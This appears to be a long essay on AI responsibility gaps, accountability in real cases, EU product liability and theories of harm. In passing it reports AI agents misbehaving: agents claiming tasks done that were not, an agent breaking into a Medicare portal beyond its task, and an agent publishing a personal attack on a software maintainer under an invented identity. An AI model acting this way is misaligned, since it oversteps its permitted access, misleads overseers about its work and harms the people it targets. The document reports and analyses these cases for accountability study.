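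Kiener may overstate the abundance. The lorry driver's case is persuasive partly because the driver was at the wheel. Suppose 300 people worked on Ruth's robot, and one of them approved a camera update that slightly affected what it detected that afternoon. On Kiener's view, that employee would wrong Ruth by refusing to answer her questions, but it is much harder to call the employee callous for leaving them to the supermarket. If callousness is our evidence for answerability, that evidence is weaker for people less directly involved in the accident. Fewer people would then be answerable, which would make it easier to choose between them.

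### Volunteers and supervisors

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is for somebody to volunteer. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier paper by Kiener, considers whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. The philosopher David Enoch had argued that the lorry driver can and should do something similar. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply that, under strict answerability, the volunteer was already answerable. When the supermarket's head of robotics tells Ruth to bring her questions to him, he gives her permission to single him out, so she does him no injustice by accepting.

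He cannot volunteer for blame in the same way. If he did something blameworthy, there was no gap, and if he did not, accepting blame does not make him blameworthy. Enoch himself thinks that people cannot choose to accept blame. A manager who joined after the accident is in an even weaker position because she did not contribute to it, and Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for what happened before she arrived. Ruth also cannot rely on anyone to volunteer. Companies could deal with this by deciding in advance whose job it is to answer for an accident.

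Baum and colleagues describe such a job for people who use AI agents. In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her professional correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every action, but she would miss much of what matters to her if she looked only at overall patterns. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may do alone, which considerations it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterwards she compares these instructions with the record of what the agent did and revises the instructions.

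On their view, she meets her obligation to guard against harm by doing this work, which also settles what she must answer for. Suppose the agent declines one student's requests so often that he loses his supervision, though no single refusal looked wrong. He can demand an answer from her even if she wrote the instructions carefully and cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests. She may be able to justify or excuse the pattern, but if not, she should apologise. If she never read the record, she is also open to blame. If the agent ignored sound instructions because of how its provider built it, the provider must answer too, and both can be fully answerable for the same harm.

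This proposal is more practical than asking who controlled each message, but it depends on an accurate record. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, so an overseer cannot rely on the agent's own account. They also admit that written instructions and regular reviews can end up giving only the appearance of control, and that people without support will not keep up with the work. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until someone can oversee it properly. They do not address cases with several agents and several users, where it may be hardest to determine who should be answerable.

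### Whether an answer can replace blame

Kiener expects the objection that blame is still missing. He replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but people don't call that a gap. Once there is a fair and workable system in which people answer for harm, he sees no further need for blame unless an inquiry reveals that someone was at fault. Those who believe in responsibility gaps have to explain what else blame would provide.

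Ruth's case can help to test this. The head of robotics meets her, acknowledges that his robot broke her wrist, describes how his team had tested it and tells her what they have changed. This gives her recognition and some assurance that it won't happen again. She doesn't yet have any money, and Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. She may not have much of an explanation either. The lorry driver can say what he saw and did, but the head of robotics may only be able to describe the tests, not why the robot preferred that exit. Kiener holds that people can answer for harm without a detailed explanation, but Ruth may still have wanted one.

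Ruth may also want someone to suffer for it. John Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people have this wish but there is no one to punish, and he worries that such gaps will undermine trust in the legal system. Königs answers that courts can still punish the careless, which may satisfy many people, and that we should not cater to retributive wishes beyond that. If everyone involved took care, this seems right, and Ruth has no claim to see someone punished, even though her anger is understandable.

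An answer is a worse substitute for blame when someone was at fault but the inquiry failed to identify them. Ruth might then accept a courteous meeting with a volunteer and stop looking for the person who ignored the warnings. A company that knows this could happen has a reason to offer such meetings early.

### Whether the missing blame matters

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it, one will die whatever the doctor decides, and that patient's family will have reason to grieve and protest. As Da Silva explains the argument, people can deny that such choices are tragic, bear the burden of making them, or delegate them. Danaher thinks each response is sometimes appropriate. Delegating the choice to a machine, which feels no anguish, spares the doctor,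 and this may be worth doing even if nobody is then to blame for the death.

The hospital still has to decide how the machine ranks patients. If its managers set the machine to favour whoever is more likely to survive, they have made the tragic choice in advance for every future pair of patients, without meeting them. This may relieve the doctors, but the families can ask the managers to defend the rule, so responsibility has moved to the managers. If nobody knows how the machine ranks patients, there may well be a gap, but then the families have a good reason to object to the machine. The argument also gives us no reason to welcome a gap in Ruth's case, because no one faced a tragic choice when the robot hit her.

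Königs argues more generally that responsibility gaps are nothing to worry about, even in war, where Sparrow thought them unacceptable. The usual rules of just war require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow all these rules while using a weapon whose actions nobody is responsible for, and if the army breaks them, having someone to blame does not undo the breach.

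Sparrow's remaining claim is that respect for our enemies requires someone to be responsible for killing them. Königs treats this as a demand for a symbol. He thinks that saving even one life with autonomous weapons would matter more than the symbol, and that an army could show respect in other ways, such as by building a monument to the people the weapons killed. But Sparrow also thought that relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why. They could not learn this from a monument, but they could learn at least part of it from an officer who had to answer to them.

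Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about what "gap" means. Königs defines a gap as a case where nobody is to blame because of the machine's autonomy, and leaves open whether anyone minds. He adds that if the word implied a problem, he would say that gaps do not exist. We would still have to decide whether it is bad that nobody is to blame.

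### Redesigning responsibility

There is another way to challenge Matthias's assumption that responsibility requires control. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, think the dispute persists because people have different conceptions of responsibility. If responsibility requires control, and nobody controls a learning machine, there is a gap. If it requires only something like supervision, the person who supervises the machine can be responsible for what it does.

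They would ask what responsibility is for, and whether a conception that avoids gaps would serve that purpose equally well. The functions they name include a "desert function", a "ledger function" and an "incentive function". They do not think studying how people use the word "responsibility" can settle the matter, because the present conception may not be the best one.

On the conception based on supervision, a person is responsible for what a machine does if it was her job to watch over it, she had the means to stop it, and it did something she was supposed to prevent. The depot manager reviews the robots' routes every night. On the day of the accident, a robot learned its short cut at two o'clock and hit Ruth at three. The manager neither controlled the route nor could have foreseen it, so she is not responsible on Matthias's conception. She is responsible on the supervision conception,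 so adopting it closes the gap.

The new conception works well as an incentive. A manager who will be responsible for any accident has a reason to prevent accidents even where nobody could prove that she was careless, so she might start checking the routes every hour. But the new conception is bad at matching people with what they deserve. The manager in this case did her job conscientiously, and calling her responsible does not change what she did or knew, so Ruth has no more reason to resent her than before.

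Redefining responsibility invites the charge of changing the subject. Himmelreich and Köhler assume that people can make a concept precise in many ways "without a change in topic". Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's test is whether the two conceptions serve the same function. By that test, the new conception is still about responsibility if the point of responsibility is to encourage care. If the point is to pick out the people who deserve resentment, the new conception is about something else, and adopting it does not close the original gap.

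Himmelreich and Köhler could answer that nobody is entitled to assume that desert matters most. But Sparrow objected that blaming the officer would be unfair, and a new definition does not change that. It seems better to leave blameworthiness alone and give supervisors a separate, separately named duty to answer for harm or pay compensation. This would follow van de Poel's advice to design specific concepts and leave generic ones like responsibility as they are. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the concept of a gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

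### Companies, ships and machines

The remaining assumption is that we cannot blame the machine. But we do blame companies, which are not human either. Pettit, who gave the example of the committee and the pay cut, concludes that we should hold such organisations responsible as well as their members. The philosopher Christian List extends this to AI. As Da Silva summarises his view, we can treat an AI system like a company if it meets the conditions for responsibility; otherwise, we should require someone else to accept strict liability for the harm it causes.

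The comparison holds better in theory than in practice. When Ruth complains to the supermarket, people there can understand her complaint, feel ashamed, pay her and change the rules, but a robot has no people inside it to do these things. Da Silva adds that an AI system that cannot hold money cannot pay compensation. List's fallback of strict liability would get Ruth paid but leave her with no one to blame.

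In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that language models trained in the usual way can never meet the conditions for responsibility. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers, express those preferences as a single score, and adjust the model until its answers score highly. Sarma holds that a responsible agent refuses to trade away some limits and stops when it is about to cross one. On this view, a single score makes everything tradeable, so if accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user earns 101, the model will sacrifice accuracy. Sarma concludes that the model is only an instrument, so there is no gap and all the responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and operate it.

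One objection is that humans pursue rewards too. Sarma replies that evolution shaped our brains by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but that a brain does not calculate reproductive success when it makes a decision. Much the same is true of a trained model, because the score shaped its parameters during training but the model does not normally use the score when it answers a user. Whether the finished model has anything like a firm limit depends on how it works, and the method of training does not settle that.

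Even if Sarma is right about the models, it does not follow that people bear all the responsibility. If a machine bears none, people bear all of it only if someone must always be responsible for the harm, which Matthias and Sparrow deny.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons, and they think we can grant some parts without the others. They avoid the question of what machines are really like. Their model is maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage, though no one thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there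 may be nobody to sue, so a state could require such agents to register and to hold money that a court can seize.

According to Leibo and colleagues, sanctions on an agent could deter other agents, satisfy people's desire for retribution, remove a faulty system and correct its behaviour. Removing or correcting a system does not depend on holding it responsible. The supermarket can switch a robot off or retrain it without calling it a person, as it would repair a van. Deterrence requires a system that anticipates losing its money and acts to keep it. An agent that runs a business might do this, but a robot that learns routes does not. If punishment has to make the offender suffer, as Sparrow held, anyone whose desire for retribution is satisfied by punishing a machine that cannot suffer is mistaken.

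Compensation is the clearest benefit, but it depends on the amount set aside. In Roman law, an owner could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents, with money held in escrow or insurance. Suppose the supermarket's robot had a fund of £5,000 and Ruth's injury cost her £8,000. If she could claim only from the fund, she would lose £3,000, and the supermarket would have saved that amount by making its robot the defendant. The proposal is therefore much more attractive for agents without owners than for those whose owners we can find.

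Agents without owners are also the hardest to sanction. Unlike a ship, an agent might copy itself and carry on under a new name, as some companies close to escape their debts and reopen as new ones. Leibo and colleagues want agents to have permanent identities, and they want the companies that supply the language models agents run on to refuse service to any agent without valid credentials. Enforcement would then depend on a few identifiable companies, which courts can already hold to account.

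## Accountability in real cases

Identifying the company behind an AI system is only the first step in holding that company to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a widely used definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He described it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or the press. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

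An actor can be accountable without being to blame, because its explanation may satisfy the forum that it did nothing wrong, and it can escape accountability for real wrongdoing if nobody with power over it asks for an explanation. Accountability also requires that someone can act on a bad answer. Kiener's lorry driver owes the child's parents an answer, but they can do nothing to him if it is a bad one. If Ruth writes to the supermarket about her wrist and gets a polite letter back, she has an explanation but, unlike a court, no way to test it or act on it.

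In four of the five cases below, part of this relation was missing or came too late.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed over 1,600 children from these families. Officials targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

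Most of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came from a reading of the law known as "all or nothing". Under this reading, a mother who received €10,000 for the year and could not document €200 of her own contribution had to repay the full €10,000. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) overstates the software's role by attributing the scandal to a fraud-detection algorithm. The tax office introduced its risk model in 2013, years after the false accusations began, and used it to choose which applications an official should check.

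Parents could appeal, the protection Narayanan finds missing from many automated decisions, but this did not save them because the forums that needed to question the all-or-nothing approach had accepted it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the approach until October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a role.

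The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Its leader, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed on as prime minister until 2024. By early 2024 the state had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, but hardly any individual has been penalised beyond losing a post.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. The department that paid benefits took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. The software would record her income as A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits. People in her position had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

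When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The arithmetic was easy to follow, so complexity does not explain how the scheme escaped scrutiny. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way had no basis in law. Members of an appeals tribunal later reached the same view, but their rulings were unpublished and each bound the department only in the case at hand. The department did not challenge the rulings and kept sending debt notices. People had a forum and sometimes won a favourable judgment, but those judgments had no consequences for the scheme.

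In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case that the debt was unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible prosecution or discipline. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Those who had already left the service could not be sanctioned under the code.

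### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the test crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate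 safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, and in 2019 a county attorney decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board got a detailed account from Uber and judged it, but the board can only make recommendations. The criminal court had the power to punish, but Vasquez was the only defendant.

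### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page of the site, however, the airline did not give this discount after travel, and it refused to pay him.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

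Every part of Bovens's relation was present, although Air Canada explained little and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal did not need that information, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and could point to the airline's own policy.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal agent in June 2026 without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, from documents tabled in parliament:

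| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
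| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

For 83 days no forum could question OpenAI about the breach, because nobody outside the company knew about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. Bovens's definition assumes that the forum knows about the conduct. With AI agents, that assumption is often the weakest point, because the developer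 holds the logs.

OpenAI explained itself in public once the committee asked. The prime minister's department then gave its judgment in *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. OpenAI has yet to face consequences. The government plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties, and its reviewers suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm by one's own AI model. But when reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no existing law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

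In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it meant to "take accountability", partly by helping to develop ways for AI developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. This work may be useful, but on Bovens's definition an actor cannot take accountability by itself, because someone else must judge its conduct.

### Four barriers and a crumple zone

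Long before any of these cases, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The first is the problem of many hands. The second is that people come to see bugs as inevitable and so hold no one responsible for them. The third is the habit of blaming the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability, where firms claim ownership of their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

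The problem of many hands fits the Dutch scandal best. A committee found that ministers, officials, parliament and judges had all contributed, so the whole cabinet could resign and each member could still regard the fault as mostly someone else's. Air Canada's defence was almost a pure case of blaming the computer, and the tribunal that heard the case rejected it.

Bugs explain less in these cases than one might expect. Robodebt's software did what officials wanted, and Uber's was not designed to handle jaywalkers. The nearest modern equivalent is probably "misalignment", the industry's word for AI systems doing things their users did not intend. Kwon told the committee that the Medicare breach had happened in "an accidental way". If people come to accept misalignment as they once accepted bugs, it will become an excuse. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, seemed to have this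 in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The human operator closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having little control over it, a problem Nissenbaum did not list. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

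Vasquez's case is close to a textbook example of what Elish describes. Uber gave her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never needs help, and then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. She was partly at fault, since she was looking at a phone when she should have been watching the road, but Elish's point does not depend on the operator's innocence. Several parties contributed to Herzberg's death, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

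The other four cases do not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. No clerk took the blame for Robodebt or the Dutch accusations, and the mistakes harmed the people the systems assessed. Air Canada and OpenAI had no operator close enough to blame. A moral crumple zone requires a person whose formal duty is to supervise everything the machine does, and companies deploy agents largely to avoid needing such a person. Blame for an agent's actions will therefore tend to fall on the company behind it, if that company can be identified.

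### When nobody can answer

Nguyen and colleagues studied cases in which, they argue, the arrangement itself leaves nobody who could be held accountable. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" and argue that writers since Nissenbaum have missed it by treating failures of accountability as obstacles to remove.

They first coded 15 papers for conditions that defeat accountability. Then they reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project of theirs. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one, meaning that they study technology together with the people around it. From the papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions in nine categories.

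| Source of the failure | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and chains of agents |
| Structural | Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor |
| Structural | Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people they cover have never heard of them |
| Technological | Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain a result or trace it to a decision |
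| Technological | Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand consequences or learn from them |
| Technological | Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or records and knowledge decay |
| Normative | Accountability displacement | People shift blame to users, other firms or the machine |
| Normative | Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or beyond control |
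| Normative | Economic-driven prioritization | Profit and speed come before accountability |

Practitioners often did not know the professional standards for their own work, a problem that came up in 20 coded passages from the interviews and in none from the literature. Scholars had far more to say than practitioners about companies presenting AI as too complex to govern.

Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and social media accounts in the name of an invented human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The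 maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Nguyen and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 conditions were present.

That count is less alarming than it looks. Two of the questions are whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. Under Nguyen and colleagues' view of AI, the answer to both is no for every AI system, including Air Canada's chatbot, yet Air Canada still had to pay. When a machine cannot be held accountable, someone else must be, unless there is no other candidate.

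Nguyen and colleagues reach more moderate conclusions than the phrase "regardless of effort" in their research question suggests. They place the conditions on a scale and hold that people could remove most of them by changing laws, incentives or contracts. A requirement to register agents, for example, might have identified the operator on the first day. In each of the five cases above, an organisation could have answered for what happened. Air Canada did, before a tribunal that could make it pay. The other four cases lacked, at least for a time, a forum with enough knowledge, independence or power. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between forums. It describes the OpenClaw attack well but explains much less about Robodebt.

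### Liability without blame

Courts often make someone pay without deciding who deserves blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this approach to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning. Ruth could therefore claim for her wrist from the robot's manufacturer, which could not avoid liability by arguing that the robot had taught itself the short cut. Matthias thought nobody could be responsible in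 that situation. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt or covered most of what the Dutch and Australian benefit claimants lost. A death like Herzberg's would count as damage, but a manufacturer might argue that a car still in testing had never gone on the market.

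In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone was at fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs claims based on fault, while the common European rules base liability on whether the product was safe enough, regardless of whether anybody behaved badly.

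Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for software but warned against confusing liability with accountability. A company can pay a victim without explaining what went wrong. Uber's quick settlement meant that Herzberg's relatives never questioned its engineers in a civil court. Lawsuits can also produce accountability, as when the Robodebt test case forced the government to admit that it had acted unlawfully. Whether a claim for money leads to an explanation depends largely on whether it reaches a court before the defendant settles.

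### Whether money answers the complaint

In Moffatt's case, the remedy nearly made up for the harm. He had lost a few hundred dollars because of bad advice, and the tribunal told the airline it was wrong and ordered it to pay him the money.

A refund did much less for people caught up in Robodebt. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts, a loss no payment could make up for. The commission could at least establish what officials had known about the law, and when, which the earlier class action settlement had not done.

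The Dutch government has tried to provide both money and recognition. Its progress report of February 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, lists acknowledging the injustice to parents as the first aim of the recovery operation, ahead of compensation. These aims have conflicted. The finance ministry wrongly classed at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid them €30,000 or more each, according to sources of the newspaper NRC cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry told the press that officials had assumed their records of letters were incomplete, and so had decided to believe parents who said they never received a letter (NL Times, 2026).

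That is easy to understand after years in which the state had believed nothing these parents said. But accountability is partly meant to establish what the tax office did to each family, and a payment on those terms does not do that. Such payments also delayed help for the real victims. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of the claims for additional compensation was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

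Some families have gone to court instead. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one wronged parent. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) put questions about the ruling to the government in parliament. The children now have a judgment against the state in their own name. To calculate the damages, someone will have to estimate how their childhoods would have gone if the tax office had never accused their parent.

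## Harm as being made worse off

A court that sets damages for those children has to compare the childhoods they had with the ones they would have had if nobody had accused their parent. Many philosophers think harm consists in this kind of difference. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off if it had not occurred, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it.

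This account explains why a bank can harm a woman by refusing her a loan that would have saved her shop, even though she has as much money after the refusal as before. It also explains why a painless killing harms the victim, who would otherwise have gone on living. The size of the harm is the difference between how well the person's life goes and how well it would otherwise have gone. Natural events such as earthquakes can also cause harm in this sense.

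### Bad states and earlier states

On most rival accounts, an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, as Johansson and Risberg explain in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. These accounts differ over what makes a state bad.

On a non-comparative account, such as Seana Shiffrin's, to be harmed is to be in a state that is bad in itself, like pain or blindness, whatever the alternative was. We can then tell that someone in agony is suffering harm without working out what else might have happened. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) objects with a case of two people who have equally dim sight. One lost her clear vision in an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon gave her partial sight. They are in the same state, but only the first has suffered a harm. The account also has trouble explaining why painless killing is a harm, since most philosophers do not think that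 being dead is bad in itself.

*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends a historical account, on which an event harms a person if it makes her worse off than she was before. This is often easier to check, because it compares two things that happened. But Johansson and Risberg describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse off than he was, yet she has clearly harmed him. The refused loan raises the same difficulty, and so does a welfare office that wrongly turns down a first application.

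*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) combines the historical and non-comparative accounts. Such an account can count the boy as harmed because chronic illness is bad in itself. It gives less support for saying that a comfortable applicant is harmed when she misses a chance to become richer, although some people would say she has only failed to gain.

### When something else would have done the same

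Ben Bradley once defended the counterfactual comparative account but came to think that two kinds of case refute it. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result.

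Suppose an employer screens CVs with two programs in sequence, and each would reject a qualified applicant because of a gap in her career. The first program rejects her, so the second never receives her CV. If the first had passed her, the second would have rejected her, so on this account the first program's rejection did not harm her. The second program did nothing. She would have had an interview without the two programs, yet apparently nothing harmed her.

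Hanna (2015) defends the account in *Harm* by distinguishing pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect, from overall harm. A life-saving operation harms the patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. Hanna thinks the heart attack harmed Batman in some respect but not overall, which would explain why he had little reason to care whether it or the cannonball killed him. To get this result, Hanna has to add that an event can be harmful in some respect because it belongs to a group of events that together leave someone worse off, as the two screening programs do.

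A harder case involves a man who chokes a philosopher in a rage. He has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered his victim. On the original account, the choking benefits the philosopher. Hanna therefore changes the baseline, the alternative with which we compare the outcome. For free actions, the baseline becomes how the victim would have fared if the attacker had not tried to hurt him at all. This gives the right answer, but the baseline is no longer what would actually have happened.

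Northcott thinks such cases are weaker evidence than they look, because people judge them inconsistently. Suppose a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon. The receptionist, who has plenty of other coupons, gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. People usually say the first guest did not harm the second. But if a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs would have done it, people say the loan shark harmed him. Both cases have the structure of the Batman case, but only the loan shark meant to hurt someone, so people may partly be judging who did wrong.

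### When someone withholds a benefit

In Bradley's other case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them.

Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin slightly. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, just as a thief harms a dying woman by stealing medicine on its way to her. But the Joker's action had this effect only through Batman's change of mind, which affected Robin in the same way, so if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only when they also think it wrong or ill-intentioned.

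The argument is good if we grant that the Joker harmed Robin, but its conclusion is harder to accept on a larger scale. Suppose a company plans a free app that detects skin cancer, then cancels it to save money. If the company would otherwise have released the app, then by this argument it has harmed everyone whose cancer the app would have caught. Some people will accept that, but others will say the company owed these strangers nothing.

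Johansson and Risberg give a version that does not involve withholding. Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs, but if he had not, he would have given him an even better one. The account implies that this generous present harmed Robin. It is hard to see why anyone not already committed to the account would believe that.

### Whether to drop the concept

Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the concept of harm with better-behaved ones. He called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and said that it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

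In the loan case, for example, a regulator could record that the applicant lost her shop, that she would have kept it with the loan, and whether the bank had broken its duties to her. It is not obvious what saying that the bank harmed her would add. This seems to me the strongest point in Bradley's favor, and it does not depend on the Batman example.

Johansson and Risberg answer that we already have a good analysis of harm: to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being. A stock market crash can adversely affect an economy even if another crash would have followed without it, so adverse effect is not a simply counterfactual idea. A gift of good golf clubs also doesn't adversely affect anyone. They admit that this analysis may be less illuminating than its rivals. It fits our judgments about harm because we use the same judgments to decide what counts as an adverse effect, and someone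 who disagrees with us about the cancelled app will also disagree about whether there was an adverse effect.

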